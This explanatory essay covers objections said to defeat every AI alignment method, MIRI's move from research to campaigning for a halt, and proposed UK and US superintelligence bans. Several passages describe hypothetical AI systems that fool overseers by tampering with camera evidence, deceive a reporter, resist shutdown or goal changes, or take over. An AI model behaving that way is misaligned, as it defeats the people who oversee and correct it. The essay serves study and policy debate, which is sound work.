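# Objections that apply to every AI alignment method, and the case for pausing or never building superintelligence

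## What a universal objection is and what can follow from it

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably act as its makers, or humanity, intend. An alignment method is any proposal for doing that, whether by training the system, inspecting its internal workings, supervising its output or some mixture of these. The problem is hardest for superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans in nearly all cognitive work, including science and strategy. Nobody has built such a system, so every claim about how to align one is partly a forecast.

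Most objections to an alignment method concern that method alone. Suppose a company trains a second AI to flag lies told by the first, and a critic finds that it misses lies told in Welsh. The company can add Welsh to the training data, or drop the detector and try something else. A universal objection applies to every known alignment method, so the company couldn't avoid it by fixing the detector or switching to another known method. Some people who accept such an objection conclude that nobody should build superintelligence until someone has answered the objection, or that nobody should ever build it.

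### How an objection comes to cover every method

In much alignment research, one person proposes a method and another looks for a case that breaks it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), makes this an explicit game. A builder proposes a way of training a model. A breaker describes a situation in which the training might go wrong, the builder says what the model ought to do there, and the breaker then describes a bad model that the same training could have produced instead. The builder then needs a new proposal, unless they can successfully object that the situation makes no sense, in which case the breaker must find another. A single failing case rules out a proposal, however unlikely the case, as long as it is logically consistent and physically possible. The researchers chose this strict rule because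 they feared that a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with too little time left to invent another.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an AI that guards a diamond. A prediction model forecasts what a security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to a human. Some of these sequences keep the diamond safe, but others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera and look just as good on screen. The prediction model must in some sense represent the difference, since it forecasts the doctored footage correctly, so the builder tries to train a "reporter" that answers questions using the information in the model.

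The builder starts by training the reporter on cases that humans can answer with certainty. The breaker points out that a reporter could score perfectly on those cases either by honestly translating the model's knowledge or by working out what a human watching the video would believe. The two methods give different answers only when the video fools the human, which is exactly when the answer matters. So the builder has people operate the vault themselves and label the results, since they know which tricks they used. The breaker imagines a reporter that simulates a sharper human who would see through those tricks. The builder adds AI assistants to widen human understanding, and the breaker supposes that the prediction model has learned something the assistants could not teach without far more computation than the original model took to train. Each proposal rules out the previous counterexample,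 but the breaker then finds a similar one.

An objection that survives this many changes of design has been tested only against the proposals people have actually made, even if it starts to look universal. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited outsiders to submit their own strategies, the Alignment Research Center said it could describe a case where each training strategy it had thought of so far would fail, and that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

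### Four examples

The first critical try is the first use of an alignment method on a system able to take over, when nobody can correct a failure. The method has to work then, although its makers could test it only on weaker systems. In the essay *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that practically all of the real lethality comes from having to succeed on this first try. He argues that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work.

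Training selects behaviour, not the goal behind it, and many goals can produce the same behaviour. *IABIED Book Review*, a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes a small example from 2022. Researchers trained an AI on a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got the coin. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* generalises the point to powerful goal-directed systems, arguing that behavioural training cannot precisely specify their final goals.

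Any measurable stand-in for what we want fails under strong optimisation. In ARC's example of a diamond in a vault, the camera image stands in for the diamond's safety. A weak search over actions mostly finds ways to keep the diamond in the vault, but a strong search also finds ways to make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there, so the image becomes less trustworthy as the system improves.

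One objection is that a weaker overseer cannot check a stronger system. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of steering language models, trains a model to produce answers that human raters will score highly. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that this method fails once the raters can no longer follow a plan or foresee its consequences. The essay cites a 2023 concession by ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us".

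Some of these objections apply more widely than others. Any method that somebody means to use must have a first use. The objection about goals assumes that developers can see and shape only behaviour, so a tool that read a system's goals directly from its network would partly avoid it. MIRI holds that modern AI development cannot verify such inner properties, and that even good tools for inspecting networks would not be enough. This is a claim about the current state of the science, which could change.

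### Why such objections bear on whether to build

Suppose method A has a 30% chance of working and method B a 20% chance, and an objection halves both, to 15% and 10%. A developer choosing between them should still pick A, because halving both chances doesn't change which is larger. But the developer's best chance of success has fallen from 30% to 15%.

That drop matters to a different decision. Score an aligned superintelligence as 1, a catastrophe as 0 and not building as 0.2, all of these figures being as made up as the others. At 30%, building beats not building; at 15%, it loses. The objection has told the developer nothing about which method to use and has reversed the answer on whether to use any. (The 0.2 hides a great deal, of course. People disagree sharply about how good or bad the world would be after a halt, and about whether a halt would hold.)

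The ranking stays the same if the objection reduces both methods' chances of success by the same proportion, but it can change if the objection affects A more. If it cuts A's chance by half, from 30% to 15%, and B's by only a tenth, from 20% to 18%, B becomes the better choice. So an objection can apply to every method and still help in choosing between them, and a critic who shows only that it applies to every method hasn't shown that it affects them all equally.

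Using many methods together may not help either. Suppose the halving comes from a 50% chance that the objection is sound and, if sound, defeats every method. Even if a developer stacked ten safeguards, any one of which would normally be enough to prevent disaster, the overall chance of safety would not exceed 50%. A single fault that defeats several safeguards at once is called a common-cause failure.

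### The argument for a halt

A halt means stopping work towards superintelligence, either temporarily or permanently. The argument for a halt based on a universal objection goes as follows.

1. The objection applies to every known alignment method.
2. If the objection goes unanswered, building superintelligence leads to catastrophe.
3. Nobody knows an answer.
4. So nobody should build superintelligence.

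The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which the builder-and-breaker game does not establish. A breaker wins by describing any way a method could fail, however unlikely. Premise 2 is true only if the method would actually fail, or is likely enough to fail that not building is the better bet. ARC's results therefore support premise 1 but leave premise 2 open. MIRI asserts premise 2 outright. Its research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon, and the reasons for that estimate make up MIRI's own case for a halt. *IABIED Book Review* also treats premise 2 as the point in dispute, since it interprets the book's call for a pause as depending on alignment being very hard.

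The conclusion should also specify a time, because the premises concern only methods known today. They support not building superintelligence today. "Never build" requires a separate argument that no possible method answers the objection. Failure to find such a method is some evidence that none exists, but it is weak evidence when the search has been short and few people have taken part.

Yudkowsky does not conclude that alignment is impossible. In the essay on MIRI's site he writes that "none of this is about anything being impossible in principle". He imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that turned out to work, and thinks that people who had it could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He worries that the first critical try will come before anyone has that textbook. Other writers draw on impossibility results to argue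 that alignment is impossible even in principle.

### Proving too much

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning would also establish something that everyone knows is false. Such an argument is faulty even if its conclusion is true. Universal objections are prone to this fault, because a claim broad enough to cover every alignment method may also cover bridges and vaccines.

*On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) argues that having only one try, with no chance to learn from failure, is not enough reason to avoid an action. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, because if the water contains a deadly poison, they will not learn from the mistake. By that standard, nobody should drink bottled water. People also sometimes get difficult engineering right the first time. The moon landing worked because engineers had learned enough in lower-stakes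 settings that resembled the real one. Carlsmith concludes that the objection also needs some reason to think that failure is reasonably likely, and some reason to think that safe experiments with AI will not teach enough about the dangerous case.

He also asks whether there has to be a first critical try, an idea he ties to the moment when AI could overpower humanity if it tried. He thinks it's plausible that no single AI system will ever be able to do so, and that this outcome is worth working for. Preventing a group of AIs from becoming able to do so together seems much harder to him, partly because people may need some powerful AIs to hold others in check.

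The missing additions came up again in the comments on *The Problem* on LessWrong, a discussion forum. Yudkowsky compared AI to a dragon raised inside a city. Whatever the keepers learn from the harmless hatchling has to carry over, correctly and at once, to an animal that can burn the city down, whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, answered that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Conditions of testing always differ from conditions of use, so a difference alone shows little, and anyone making the argument has to say what the difference is and why it matters. He granted that one difference would matter a great deal. If the AIs are working against their overseers, whether anyone sees a problem depends closely on whether a takeover would succeed. Yudkowsky agreed and named other differences, including AIs smarter than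 all of humanity and new models written by the previous generation of models.

Shlegeris is right about the logic. The repaired objection is a different kind of claim from the original because it depends on how AI systems behave as they grow more capable, which evidence can support or undermine.

The objection about overseers also needs qualifying, because people can check some answers they could not have found themselves. For example, anyone with a calculator can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them. Defenders of the objection have to argue that a superintelligence's plans are not among the answers people can check.

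### Work on it, halt, or reject the standard

Some people respond to a universal objection by trying to solve the problem it raises. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues saw little reason yet to think they were stuck, and expected significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Others call for a halt. MIRI wants progress towards superintelligence to stop until developers can make it alignable, which it thinks could take several generations of researchers. The two responses are compatible, and for MIRI the halt would give researchers time to work on the problem.

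Still others reject the standard that the objection sets. *Putting up Bumpers*, from the alignment research blog of the AI company Anthropic, proposes that developers of early general-purpose AI concentrate on catching and fixing misalignment, even if they cannot solve alignment itself. It compares this approach to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Holden Karnofsky makes a related argument in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, published on Cold Takes. He accepts that the risk is serious but denies that humanity is doomed just because nobody has yet worked out how to align an AI.

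How well this response works depends on whose standard it addresses. ARC asks for methods that survive the worst case, and a critic can fairly say that this is more than safety requires. Yudkowsky asks for much less. He says he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so the complaint about demanding proof or perfection doesn't apply to him. The bumpers must hold against whatever system the developers have built, and if that system could already take over, they too must work on the first critical try.

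Halts differ in how they end. A pause ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met. A conditional prohibition is a pause with a condition but no end date, so it lasts indefinitely if the condition is never met. A permanent ban has no condition for ending it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a conditional prohibition by treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large-scale training and dangerous research until development can go ahead without catastrophic risk, and existing safe applications would stay available.

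People use these labels inconsistently in public debate. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, released a statement calling for a conditional prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as a global ban and not a temporary pause, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Russell's comment appears in the institute's announcement, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.

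The numbered argument, if it succeeds, supports a prohibition only until somebody answers the objection. The statement also requires public buy-in, a separate condition that no technical result could satisfy. A permanent ban needs either the premise that no alignment method is possible or a reason unrelated to alignment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, another signatory, gives such a reason in Hardin when he calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary", an objection that a perfect alignment method would not answer.

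## How researchers and organisations moved from technical work to campaigning for a halt

MIRI publicly explained each change of course, so its reasons are easier to trace than most. Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. At first they wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a greater intelligence would have better morals. Yudkowsky looked into this assumption and decided it was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012, according to a history MIRI published in January 2024, it mostly built communities of people interested in clear reasoning and in risks to humanity's survival. In 2013 it made research its main focus.

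### Two research programmes

The first programme, agent foundations, was mathematical. Textbook models of decision-making usually separate the agent from its environment and connect them by a fixed channel for observations and actions. A real AI system is part of the world it reasons about, and the truth about that world may not be among the hypotheses it can consider. MIRI's researchers looked for concepts that would still apply under these conditions. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) highlights two examples. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames derive the boundary between agent and environment from a description of the world instead of assuming it. The infra-Bayesianism of Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel describes how to reason when every available hypothesis may be false.

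In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to a more engineering-heavy programme. Developers make modern AI by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers little by little until its output scores well, but nobody fully understands the resulting network. MIRI hoped to find a different practical basis for powerful AI whose workings people could follow. It kept most of the work private by default.

In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory. He also thought they were moving too slowly for the time left. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the research. MIRI listed three possible plans for its future, none of which involved asking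 governments for a halt.

### From research to "shut it down"

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan, arguing with other researchers and writing up its views. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he could not see "a way out through hard work alone". On 1 April 2022 he announced in a post that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Readers were unsure how to take a post published on April Fools' Day, but Yudkowsky was seriously arguing that humanity was not going to solve alignment in time and that people should still work to improve the odds, however poor.

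*AGI Ruin* followed in June 2022. Near the top of its list of difficulties, it claims that people can't simply decide not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and the knowledge keeps spreading. Yudkowsky already accepted the objections that now support MIRI's call for a halt, but he did not yet think a halt was possible.

That assessment changed in 2023. OpenAI's models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected, and made it seem more plausible that developers could reach dangerous AI with few or no new ideas. Outsiders also began to listen. In March, Yudkowsky published an article in TIME magazine calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, enforced by international agreement. It was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that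 ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive that year, attended a US Senate forum where the majority leader began by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday.

MIRI then set out to seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, explain its reasons to a wide audience, and continue some research. In its January 2024 update, it expected to prioritise the first two. If governments would not agree to a halt yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later.

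The communications strategy that MIRI published in May 2024 was blunter. Under the heading "Shut it Down", it set the objective of persuading the major powers to end the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, everywhere. MIRI expected ordinary political bargaining to weaken a strong law until it was useless, so it chose to state its full view and accept that some people would stop inviting it. It also declined to build demonstrations of frightening AI. It argued that the abilities that worried it most can't really be demonstrated until it is too late, which is the problem of the first critical try applied to politics.

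MIRI's spending did not grow much as the institute moved from technical work to campaigning. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023 and projected $5.6 million for 2024.

MIRI wrote in its May 2024 strategy that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic, so the halt it wants is meant to be temporary, though it may last a long time. According to a footnote in the January update, Yudkowsky and Soares both think that people at their present level of intelligence should not be attempting alignment at all. They want humanity to find ways to enhance human minds first, and to leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

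### Which reason did the work

MIRI said it moved to campaigning because nobody had answered the objections, research was too slow for the time left, and governments had become willing to listen. These reasons emerged at different times, which makes them easier to tell apart.

The objections were unanswered before the campaigning for a halt began. In 2020 MIRI's leaders were already pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen, and concluded that they should look for a better one. That was reasonable, because an unsolved problem is at least as much a reason to do research as a reason to halt. The objections alone therefore can't explain the move to campaigning.

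In December 2020, slow research progress led MIRI to end one programme, but it spent the next two years searching for other plans. MIRI said in its January 2024 update that until recently it had much more hope in a technical solution, because the difficulties of getting and enforcing an international agreement were so obvious. The audience was the new factor in 2023.

So the willingness of governments to act looks like the trigger, but it can't be the whole explanation either. An institute that expected to solve alignment within five years would have had little reason to use the opportunity to campaign for a halt. In the comments under the update, someone replying from MIRI's side said they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time. Harlan Stewart, who had recently joined MIRI's communications team, also mentioned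 both changes. He described less hope of solving the problem in time and relatively more hope that governments would slow or stop AI development.

MIRI called its policy efforts very unlikely to save humanity, but it considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to succeed. A hypothetical example shows the reasoning, though MIRI published no such figures. If MIRI had in 2020 given research a 5% chance of averting disaster and campaigning a 1% chance, it should have done research. If the chance for research then fell to 1% and the chance for campaigning rose to 2%, it should have switched, even though it expected to fail either way.

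The objections are why MIRI thinks a great deal of alignment work remains, and its forecasts are why it thinks there is little time to do it. In autumn 2023, it polled most of its researchers on how long humanity had until AI matched people across the board. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6. Someone who accepted every objection but expected to have a century could sensibly have continued technical work for a while.

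MIRI's turn to campaigning for a halt rested on a judgement about how fast alignment research was moving compared with AI capabilities, made by people who had watched their own research programme fail and could not say why. It isn't evidence that alignment is impossible. One MIRI employee, speaking only for themselves, later described a research push that they dated to 2020 and 2021 as absolutely the right bet, although essentially nothing came of it.

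Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, dissented in the January update. She agreed that MIRI could help with policy in the short term, but thought that research was its greater strength. She wanted work on safety standards, and over the next one to three years she expected persuading decision-makers inside AI companies to achieve more than regulation.

A commenter questioned the pessimism itself, estimating that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The commenter thought alignment might be in a similar state to physics in the late nineteenth century, when physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted. Progress came quickly once Einstein dropped that assumption. The commenter also thought that a general move into policy would leave fewer people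 to find the mistake in alignment research. The history of physics can't show that a similar discovery is possible in alignment, but if the estimate is roughly right, few people have looked for one.

### Other routes into campaigning

Connor Leahy came to the same position through building AI. He co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that trained large language models and released them openly. In 2022 he co-founded Conjecture, a London company set up to work on alignment, which later proposed a design for bounded systems. Andrea Miotti worked on policy at Conjecture before he founded ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies lawmakers. *A Narrow Path*, a plan that Miotti and his co-authors published in 2024, asked governments to prevent superintelligence for twenty years while they built the institutions to govern it. MIRI instead wants a pause that lasts until understanding improves.

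The two organisations also campaign differently. MIRI tries to change what policymakers and the public believe, and expects strong laws only if it succeeds, while ControlAI drafts legislation. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a British prohibition on superintelligence as a first step towards an international agreement, and credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with helping to write the bill.

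David Krueger came from university research, where he co-wrote the 2022 paper on the video-game experiment with the coin. He later founded Evitable, a non-profit that tries to inform and organise the public against the race to superintelligence. His reasons go beyond misaligned goals. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper he co-wrote, argues that people could gradually lose influence over economies, cultures and governments as AI replaces them in each, even if no system ever attempts a takeover. Making every system do as its owner intends would not prevent that. Anyone persuaded by the paper would still have a reason to campaign after a breakthrough in alignment, whereas MIRI's case for a halt would be much weaker.

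### What separates them from those who kept doing technical work

Paul Christiano's team found a counterexample to every training strategy it tried in his builder-and-breaker game, but he continued doing technical work and later led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked with him at OpenAI on having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, became chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. Neither thinks the problem is solved or the danger is small. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, far below the estimates of MIRI's leaders.

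Disagreement about how bad the odds are is part of the explanation, but even 22% would make many people want a halt. In a 2023 post on safety policies, Christiano himself wrote that a global, lasting and well-enforced pause could reduce the risk significantly. He added that it would have downsides and seemed unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger, and that a pause by Western countries alone would have more ambiguous effects.

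The groups disagree most about what can be learned before the first critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano accepted many of Yudkowsky's claims about the risk. But he argued that researchers can learn from earlier failures even if they must succeed on the first critical try, and he expected AI systems to speed up alignment research before any of them could take over. If he is right, each year of technical work adds some safety even though no method yet survives every counterexample. Yudkowsky's view implies that most of that work produces methods that will fail on the critical try.

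The second belief, about whether a halt is politically achievable, can by itself determine whether someone campaigns or does technical work. Between 2020 and 2022, MIRI had almost no hope in existing alignment methods but kept looking for technical plans because it thought a worldwide halt was even less likely. People who share MIRI's view of the objections may therefore continue technical research because they have more confidence in it than MIRI does, or less confidence in governments. The two groups also overlap, since MIRI still funds research and researchers can sign a petition without leaving their laboratories.

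### The 2025 statement

The campaigns' largest public success is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, along with people from politics, religion and entertainment who disagree on most other issues.

The statement's brevity helped it attract such different signatories, but it left hard questions open. Lifting the prohibition depends on scientific consensus and public support, yet the statement does not specify how many scientists make a consensus, who would count them or how to measure public support. Someone who thinks the alignment problem needs ten years of work and someone who thinks it has no solution could both sign, because they disagree only about whether scientists will ever reach that consensus. That kind of agreement is harder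 to reach on a law, because someone has to define what the law forbids and decide when it ends.

### The British bill

On 8 September 2026, Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. In ControlAI's version from before the introduction, the bill's stated purpose is to "achieve and maintain the effective prevention" of superintelligence within the United Kingdom.

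According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to displace, circumvent or render ineffective the human authorities responsible. This avoids having to measure intelligence, but the only conclusive proof that a system can defeat the authorities is that it has done so. The bill therefore also provides for monitoring and restricting "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to such a system. The bill's practical effect would depend mostly on how officials used that power.

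The government declined to support the bill. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported on the day it was introduced that ministers were exploring narrower measures on national security and that the bill was unlikely to become law. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Sobel had introduced it as a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law because the government controls most of Parliament's time (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*).

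The bill's second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's principles, was due on Friday 13 November, but they probably did not reach it. Five days later, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a forthcoming debate led by a Plaid Cymru MP as the Commons' first on the subject, which would be odd if MPs had just debated Sobel's bill. Private members' bills often go undebated because the day's time runs out. The evidence here is only a headline, however, and Parliament's official record would show whether MPs debated the bill.

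Ministers have moved much closer to the campaigners' account of the danger. In December 2025 the junior minister Narayan (2025) said only, in the written parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence*, that superintelligence was the subject of considerable debate and that the government must take the possibility seriously. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, at which AI might improve itself with little or no human involvement. He cited a letter in which the AI Security Institute found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

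That is close to the first and third premises of the argument for a halt, that the objections reach every known method and that nobody has an answer, but Burnham did not conclude that a halt is needed. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails, none of them a prohibition, that he wants the G20 countries to agree on in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027: human control over AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good ends. The campaigners can fairly reply that a commitment to keep humans in control is empty if nobody knows how to do it. But Burnham's position resembles that of the institute advising him, which accepts that today's methods may fail but keeps testing and improving them.

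### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a much more detailed law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reports disagree about when they introduced it. MeriTalk gives 3 September 2026, but Sanders's office still called the legislation "forthcoming" that day in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) covered the proposal on 23 September. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives 23 September for the Senate bill, S. 5493, and 24 September for the House bill, H.R. 10538.

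The bill's definition of superintelligence changed between its announcement and its introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill as introduced covered systems that exceed human performance across most domains or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to the sponsors' release as reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A chatbot that equals people at writing, translation, programming and examinations would arguably have met the first definition but may not meet the second.

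The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, and only another act of Congress could lift the ban. It would also pause work on "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy one that was not already released. The Standard reports that "advanced" covers any system trained with at least 10^25 operations (ten trillion trillion), a threshold that the head of the department would adjust each year.

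Neither the pause nor the ban matches the argument from universal objections. The pause could end with every objection unanswered, since the department would only need staff and rules. Those rules might require answers, but the bill leaves that to the department. The ban would stay in force even if every scientist accepted an alignment method. The October 2025 statement instead attaches its conditions to the prohibition itself.

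HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI*, a Chinese-language report from Hong Kong, says the bill would also forbid developing, deploying, owning or funding systems that show warning signs of superintelligence, even if they are not superintelligent. These signs include evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, improving the design of weapons of mass destruction, and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds better AI. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. A company could lose its assets and its right to exist.

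Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This is a fair reading. The sponsors justify the bill by pointing out that AI models can already get round restrictions to hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research into smarter AI, and these abilities closely resemble the forbidden warning signs. A supporter could answer that the bill is meant to catch these abilities, and that the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous ones from existing systems. That answer concedes that the law would reach products people use now. It also relies heavily on developers being able to remove an ability reliably, which is an unsolved technical problem.

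The midterm elections of 3 November improved the bill's chances but did not make it likely to pass. Democrats won both chambers, and the next day Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original House sponsors, urged them to make a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence their top priorities from the first day. Landes warns in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* against reading the results as a vote for those priorities. Voters passed about 33 measures restricting data centres, mostly out of concern over electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

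Both bills remained in committee after the election, and bills lapse if they have not passed by the end of a Congress. Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs after the new Congress meets in January 2027, when Democrats will control the committees that decide whether a bill gets a hearing. President Trump's administration opposes burdensome regulation of AI and has ruled out mandatory licensing before the release of new models. If he vetoed the bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, including many Republicans.

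## The case for halting until the objections are answered

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares argued for a halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI had posted a shorter version of the argument, *The Problem*, on its website that February. The book predicts that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding. *The Problem* forecasts extinction under almost the same condition, and neither text claims that alignment is impossible.

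### Why they expect a superintelligence to be lethal

MIRI doubts that AI will stall at the level of the best human scientists. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can enlarge an AI by adding hardware. MIRI points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go from scratch and surpassed every human player in three days, without training on any human games. Go is an easy case, though, because a program can play against itself any number of times and the winner is always clear. New technology usually needs physical experiments, which take time however fast the experimenter thinks. MIRI accepts this, but expects a fast enough AI to work as the designers of space probes do, with careful planning, simulations and few real tests.

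MIRI uses Stockfish, the leading chess program, to explain what it means by a goal. Stockfish has no human-like desires, but if an opponent blocks one line of attack, it finds another. MIRI argues that any system able to finish long projects in a surprising world will behave like this, because such projects mostly involve getting past obstacles. People can also be obstacles. A system is less likely to reach its goal if someone switches it off or gives it a different one, so it has a reason to prevent both.

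This would matter less if developers could choose the system's goal, but MIRI thinks they can't. It compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people ended up wanting sweet and fatty food. That craving led them to nutritious food until they learned to make junk food. MIRI expects training to produce similar substitute goals, which match the developers' intentions only until the system has new options.

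Almost any goal a superintelligence might have is easier to reach with more energy, materials and control. People use the same resources, and they could build a rival system. Some optimists answer with comparative advantage, the economic principle that a party who is better at everything still gains by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that people did not keep trading with horses once they had cars.

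### One difficulty in many plans

In July 2022 Soares published *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, in which he examined whether about a dozen research plans dealt with what he calls the sharp left turn. This is the point at which a system's abilities start to carry over to many new fields at once, while its alignment does not. He is thinking of human history, in which people became able to do a vast range of things that evolution never selected them for, including inventing birth control.

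One plan, proposed by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that developers could ask a system whether it was plotting to deceive them and how to fix it. Soares replied that nobody knows how to build even an AI whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. In his view, developers could train a system to make diamond-like things in many settings, but it would do something else after the sharp left turn. Diamond is also a far simpler target than truth, since it is carbon atoms in a particular lattice. To define truthfulness, someone has to settle which ways of translating an AI's alien concepts into human ones count as manipulation. So a developer who could make an AI stay truthful through the turn would already have solved the problem that truthfulness was supposed to help with.

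Eliciting latent knowledge, the approach behind ARC's diamond-in-a-vault example, looks quite different because it doesn't rely on the AI's own honesty. Developers would use a reporter, a system meant to reveal what the AI knows, to catch the AI contemplating deception, and then train the tendency away. Soares objects that the AI may gain new abilities outside training, as people gained most of their technology through culture, not genes, and that further training may then not correct it quickly enough. The AI may also develop concepts the reporter can't interpret. He compares this to a brain scanner that worked well on every mammal up to the primates and then had to interpret someone thinking about topology. A reporter that could keep up would itself have to be extremely capable, and developers would need a way to keep it truthful through its own sharp left turn, which is the same problem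 they face under Cotton-Barratt's plan.

Soares invented most of the dialogues in the survey, checked few of them with the people concerned, and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of the plans. He also didn't try to prove that a sharp left turn will happen. The survey shows how one difficulty could defeat very different plans, but not how likely that difficulty is. Someone who expects abilities to grow gradually could accept what he says about the reporter and still think developers will have time to improve it.

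Soares did credit John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions with attacking the real problem, though he expected it to fail. Wentworth suspects that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, in which case people could learn to recognise the concepts of an alien mind. In his preceding post, *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares said he was pessimistic because almost nobody was working on the parts of alignment that seemed most central to him. He called it "flatly false" that he was pessimistic because alignment was extraordinarily difficult on a technical level. On its own, this neglect is a reason to recruit researchers. At the time, he dismissed global coordination as impossible, though he encouraged people to prove him wrong.

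### Why partial methods may not add up

Many safety researchers never expected one method to be enough. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that no single brilliant idea will solve the problem, and that safety will come from "defense in depth", also called the Swiss cheese approach. Every method has holes, but several methods together can still block everything if their holes are in different places. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) points out that this works only to the extent that the methods' failures are uncorrelated.

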